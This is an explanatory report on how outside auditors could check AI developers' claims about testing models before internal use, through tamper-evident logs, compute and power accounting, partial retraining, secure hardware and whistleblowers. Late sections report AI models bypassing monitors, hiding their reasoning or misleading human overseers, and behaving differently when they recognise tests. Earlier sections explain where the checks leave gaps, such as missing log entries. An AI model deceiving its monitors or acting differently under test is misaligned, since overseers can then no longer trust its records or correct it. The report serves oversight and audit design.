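METR's longest series of reviews covers Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. METR has published five of these reviews since October 2025, on sabotage, misalignment and the automation of AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions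 and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

This was a valuable criticism, but METR was judging an argument rather than compliance. A company that publishes every risk report its framework requires, on time, can comply fully even if the reasoning is poor, while one that publishes an excellent report a month late can be in breach. Under the 2025 proposal for third-party compliance reviews, an outsider would look for such breaches by comparing what the company did with what its framework says. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic promised a review of this kind, covering its main procedures, about once a year. METR's five reviews do not serve this purpose because they examine the content of risk reports.

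The four assessments at OpenAI don't do it either, as Mowshowitz points out. The closest thing planned is Transluce's return to OpenAI in early 2027, for about eight weeks. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results inform model release decisions. If that information includes the dates of the tests and approvals and a full list of releases, Transluce could check whether OpenAI had the results before each decision.

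## Evidence that does not depend on the developer's word

Even an evaluator who works inside an AI company mostly reads records that the company's systems produced. But chip makers, cloud providers, former employees and victims of accidents may hold evidence that the company doesn't control. How much this evidence can establish depends on the developer's claim, which might be, for example, that it tested every model before internal use.

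This is harder to check than a claim about customers, who know when they first got access to a model. Outsiders rarely know when employees did. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Its definition of internal use includes versions of public models with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters, so the list of models could be long. Safety testing is also a use of the model, so the claim needs a cut-off, such as when anyone outside the testing team first gets access.

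To confirm the claim, an auditor needs a full list of models, the date each one passed the cut-off, and proof that a genuine test had finished by then. A single untested model would refute the claim. The order of events is already in dispute at OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advised the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after, which implies that some of its evaluations came too late.

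The evidence may also disappear quickly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a company survey, lists one safeguard as logging all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. A company that kept them for only 30 days would have no logs from January to show an auditor in July.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect changes made to records after a certain date. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. A file always produces the same hash unless someone changes it, and changing even one letter produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

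1. The company's software writes the first entry and computes its hash.
2. It hashes each later entry together with the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on every entry so far.
3. At regular intervals, the company sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. The hash does not reveal the entries.
4. An auditor later takes the full log, computes the hashes again and compares the result with the hash that the outsider kept.

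Here is a log with three entries and invented hashes, which are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March: test of model A finished | None | 7c1e |
| 5 March: staff began using model A | 7c1e | b40a |
| 9 March: staff began using model B | b40a | 19f3 |

The company sends 19f3, the last hash in its log, to the regulator on 10 March. In June it notices that nobody tested model B, and inserts a false entry for a test on 8 March. This changes every later hash, and the log now ends in, say, e27d. The auditor can tell that this is not the log the company had on 10 March.

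If an engineer had written the false entry on 8 March itself, the hash the company sent the regulator would already have included it, and the auditor would find no mismatch. The auditor would also find no mismatch if staff had begun using a model C on 6 March and nobody had made an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it protects only the events that reach the recorder.

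Sending the hash to an outsider is essential. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a similar log for robots, warns that an attacker could otherwise delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain. A company that lodges a hash every evening can rewrite at most a day's entries without detection, and longer gaps between hashes leave more entries open to change. If the company runs the log entirely by itself, outsiders still have to trust the company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

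The technology is old and needs little computing time. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) traces it to early work on secure logging by Schneier and Kelsey and by Bellare and Yee, and *Agent Flight Recorder* is designed to add less than a millisecond per event. A regulator could require developers to lodge hashes now, without waiting for new research.

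Web browsers partly solve the problem of missing entries. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites record them in public logs, and the main browsers reject a certificate without proof that it is in a log. An AI developer could similarly configure its servers to refuse to load a model unless a test of that model has been logged. The developer controls those servers, so the auditor would still have to check that staff could not bypass the rule.

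### Accounting for computing power

Model C may be missing from the log, but training it required chips, and other companies know how many chips they sold or rented to the developer. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that governments track chip sales so that nobody could build a large secret cluster. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights (the numbers a model learns during training) held in its memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to show where those weights came from. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. They could find a hidden run only if the sample included a chip that had saved a record while being used for that run.

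An auditor can do something simpler with ordinary business records. Suppose a cloud provider's bills show that the developer had 100,000 chips for 181 days, or 434.4 million chip-hours. The developer attributes 420 million of these to declared training, experiments, customers, repairs and idle time, leaving 14.4 million unexplained. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained hours would allow

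14.4 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about a fifth of the computing that brings a model under California's law. If the rest of the accounts are accurate, the auditor can rule out a hidden training run above that threshold. But the developer could still have hidden a modified version of an existing model, which may take far less computing to make but counts as a model for internal use.

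In this example, an outsider provides the total, but the developer provides the breakdown. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers disclose how much computing power their internal models use, and share sensitive figures confidentially with third parties or regulators. The auditor would still need a way to test those figures.

A data centre's electricity use might provide such evidence. During a large training run, chips alternate between intense calculation and exchanging results, about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect this rhythm with a meter that the operator does not control. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% rate of false alarms.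 Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. Small experiments suggested that this disguise would require roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. The study used no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by a single real chip. Kimpson made a reference recording during declared work, then flagged any later current that looked different. This caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training. But if someone had corrupted the reference recording, the check could miss hidden training without warning, so an auditor would have to supervise that recording closely.

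The two methods could help an auditor find an undeclared training run, and the auditor could then ask what model it produced. Neither method is designed to show which model is running or whether anyone has tested it.

### Re-running parts of the training

Computing accounts show how much work the chips did, but the developer could still describe that work falsely. The auditor could check the description by repeating all the training. However, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as every AI developer combined. The paper proposes checking small parts of the training instead.

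In one scheme, the developer saves a checkpoint, or copy of the model's weights, at regular intervals and gives the checkpoints to the verifier with the training data and code. The verifier chooses a segment between two checkpoints, repeats the training, and compares the result with the developer's second checkpoint. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic prevent an exact match, so the verifier calculates an error by dividing the distance between the two results by roughly the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the repeated training ended 0.1 units from the developer's checkpoint, the error is about 1%. An error much larger than those in honest repetitions suggests that the developer did something it did not declare, such as training on extra data.

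Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less compute. A model temporarily memorizes the text it has just trained on, so the checkpoint saved after a segment should predict that segment's data unusually well. Running this test on 1% of the data would take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, not counting any segments that the verifier repeats in full. The developer must also derive the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that would lead to the same model.

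The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and others used models with up to a billion. The scheme can miss small additions of data. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts and nobody knows the training data in advance. This is a serious gap, because frontier developers now run reinforcement learning at very large scale, including in the run METR is studying at OpenAI.

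*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines spot-checks with the kind of hash that tamper-evident logs use. The trainer first publishes a hash covering a batch of checkpoints. A random number generated only after that determines which segments are checked, so the trainer cannot prepare only the ones that will be checked. If a tenth of the segments were fabricated, checking 30 would catch at least one about 96% of the time.

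Nguyen and colleagues also compared statistics from each training run with those from an honest run. This comparison could not expose a fabricated run that reused genuine statistics, but rerunning segments of the training could. The largest models tested had only 500,000 weights, about 1/250 as many as GPT-2. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trained its own reference model. That would be too expensive to do routinely for a frontier model.

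*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check training when a customer pays an outside provider to adapt a model. A committee repeats randomly chosen parts of the training and compares the resulting changes to the weights. The method detected every attack the researchers tried and wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest checks in the settings they tested. It added 14.3% to the computing needed for further training of Qwen3, an openly available language model, excluding a one-off calibration.

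Those results depend on an honest majority on the committee, an honest calibration, and a provider that keeps the necessary files. The customer also publishes the full training plan in advance. A frontier developer writes its own plan and can change it, so a regulator would have to require the developer to file the plan before training starts and each change before it takes effect.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged that re-running parts of a developer's training could be feasible within one to five years. This would be done in a data centre that both sides trust, since checkpoints and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Accounting for how the developer's computing power is used would strengthen these checks, because fabricating a convincing training record also takes computing power, as *Verifying International Agreements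 on AI* (2025) points out.

Proof that a model came from a declared training run does not show that anyone tested it, but a developer could use the same approach for tests. Before giving staff access, it would send the regulator a hash of the model's weights, the test questions and the answers. An auditor could later open the files, confirm that they match the hash, and rerun some of the questions on the same model. If the scores agreed, the auditor would have strong evidence that genuine results existed on the day the regulator received the hash. The auditor would still need to know whether any staff had used the model before then.

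### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Developers may refuse to show an auditor their model's weights, and auditors may want to keep their test questions secret. Both could keep their secrets by running the test in a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware produces a signed statement of the software it loaded, called an attestation, and the signature can be traced to a manufacturer's key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that protects the main processor and several AI chips together and encrypts the links between them.

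*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks this way. An attestation could show which test ran on which model and what the result was, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using the technology for regulation still needs research and development. The auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer. Su and colleagues report that researchers have also found weaknesses in AI systems running on this kind of hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that frontier models run on many chips, so an auditor may learn little from one chip's attestation.

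An attestation that a safeguard ran is also weak evidence that the safeguard works. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains how attestation can prove that the expected program is running. The program could run as expected and still allow a dangerous request.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data behind it, and it does not require trust in a chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a given model produced an answer, proofs that each training step followed the declared method, and proofs of a narrower fact about the training. To check the developer's claim, an auditor could ask for proof that the answers in the test file came from the model whose hash the regulator holds.

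The main obstacle to proving how a model was trained is the computation required. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as substantially harder than proving a model's answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computation needed for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights by adding up measurements of individual operations on artificial data, which is much easier than proving a complete training run.

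Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can make it very difficult to submit false test results, but they produce no evidence about a model that the developer ran on ordinary chips without disclosing it.

### People and companies with their own evidence

An employee who used model C can tell a regulator that it exists. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It recommends financial rewards, legal protection, anonymous reporting, enough staff and money, and advice for people who are deciding whether to report. Everyone in the sample spoke up, so the cases cannot show how often employees stay silent.

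The EU's AI Office has a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. The follow-up questions matter because officials cannot easily judge how much an anonymous person knows. An auditor can check little from a complaint like "They don't test properly", but could find a missing entry in the developer's records if told the name of a model and the week staff began using it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the question of whether legal protection for whistleblowers should extend to contractors. It probably should, since contractors may run some of the tests.

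Employees of OpenAI have already given journalists this kind of evidence. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees wrote the emails months before the Hugging Face attack, so they were not speaking in hindsight. But the emails are about monitoring and do not show that OpenAI left a particular model untested.

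David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and criticised AI companies' safety culture, as thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes. An auditor would want to ask him how his team got the test results for each report and whether anyone removed results from a draft.

Cloud providers can confirm how many chips a developer rented and when. The auditor should ask them directly, as EY should have asked Wirecard's bank. But a cloud provider may have invested in the developer, and a developer with its own data centres may not need one. Customers know little about a developer's internal use of a model, but business partners with early access can help. If a partner received a model on 1 March and the developer's log dates the test to 4 March, the auditor has a good reason to ask when employees first used the model.

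Affected third parties have their own logs, as Hugging Face did, but only of incidents that reach their systems. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), which relays an Axios report. OpenAI had disclosed six cases of concerning behaviour in the preceding weeks. The gap suggests that most incidents have no outside victim who could check whether the company's list includes them. It does not prove concealment, because the figures may count different things and most of the incidents are not known to have caused tangible harm.

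### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, but without anyone at the company intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. Its software measures how well a model detects tests and how easy each test is to detect.

Recognising a test matters partly because it can change how a model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

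The effect may differ between models and tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studies 37 openly available models and separates the ability to detect a test from any change in safety-related behaviour. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

A developer's claim that it tested every model before internal use can be true even if the models recognised the tests, but the results are then weaker evidence that the models were safe to use. An auditor could check how recognisable the tests were and compare the models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in ordinary work. If the developer did test each model before internal use, there was no ordinary work to examine when it approved that use. A single test before internal use is therefore not enough, because the comparison has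 to be made later.

### AI systems that write the records

AI systems now write code, run tests and monitor other AI systems, so they may produce some of the evidence about themselves. IBTimes UK relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources are unnamed, and nobody has published the underlying tests.

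Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and generating data. In its risk report on the model, the company rated the overall risk of sabotage by the model as very low but not negligible. It reasoned in part that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. That argument could fail for a more capable model, even if the company followed the same procedures and its monitoring records looked just as reassuring.

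An auditor should find out which records an AI system wrote and which ones it could edit. Storing hashes of the records outside the company at short intervals would expose later edits by an AI agent, but not entries that were misleading when the agent wrote them. To catch those, a person or an unrelated tool would have to compare a sample of entries with the raw data.

Brundage and colleagues expect that only the highest of their assurance levels would let auditors rule out serious deception by a company. The table shows, for four kinds of claim, the best evidence that is available now or close to practical use.

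| Claim | Best available evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A test was run | A hash of the model and results, lodged with an outsider before use began, and a partial repeat of the test | Earlier use of the model, and models missing from the list |
| A safeguard works | Independent attempts to defeat it in the system people actually use, and an attestation that the same version is still running | Attacks nobody tried, and models that behave better in tests |
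| An incident list is complete | Logs held by affected third parties, insiders' reports, and monitoring data that AI agents cannot edit | Incidents that nobody noticed or that left no trace outside the company |
| A risk is low | Outside experts' review of the unredacted evidence, repeats of the most important tests, and behaviour in ordinary use | Undiscovered abilities, and disagreement about what the evidence implies |
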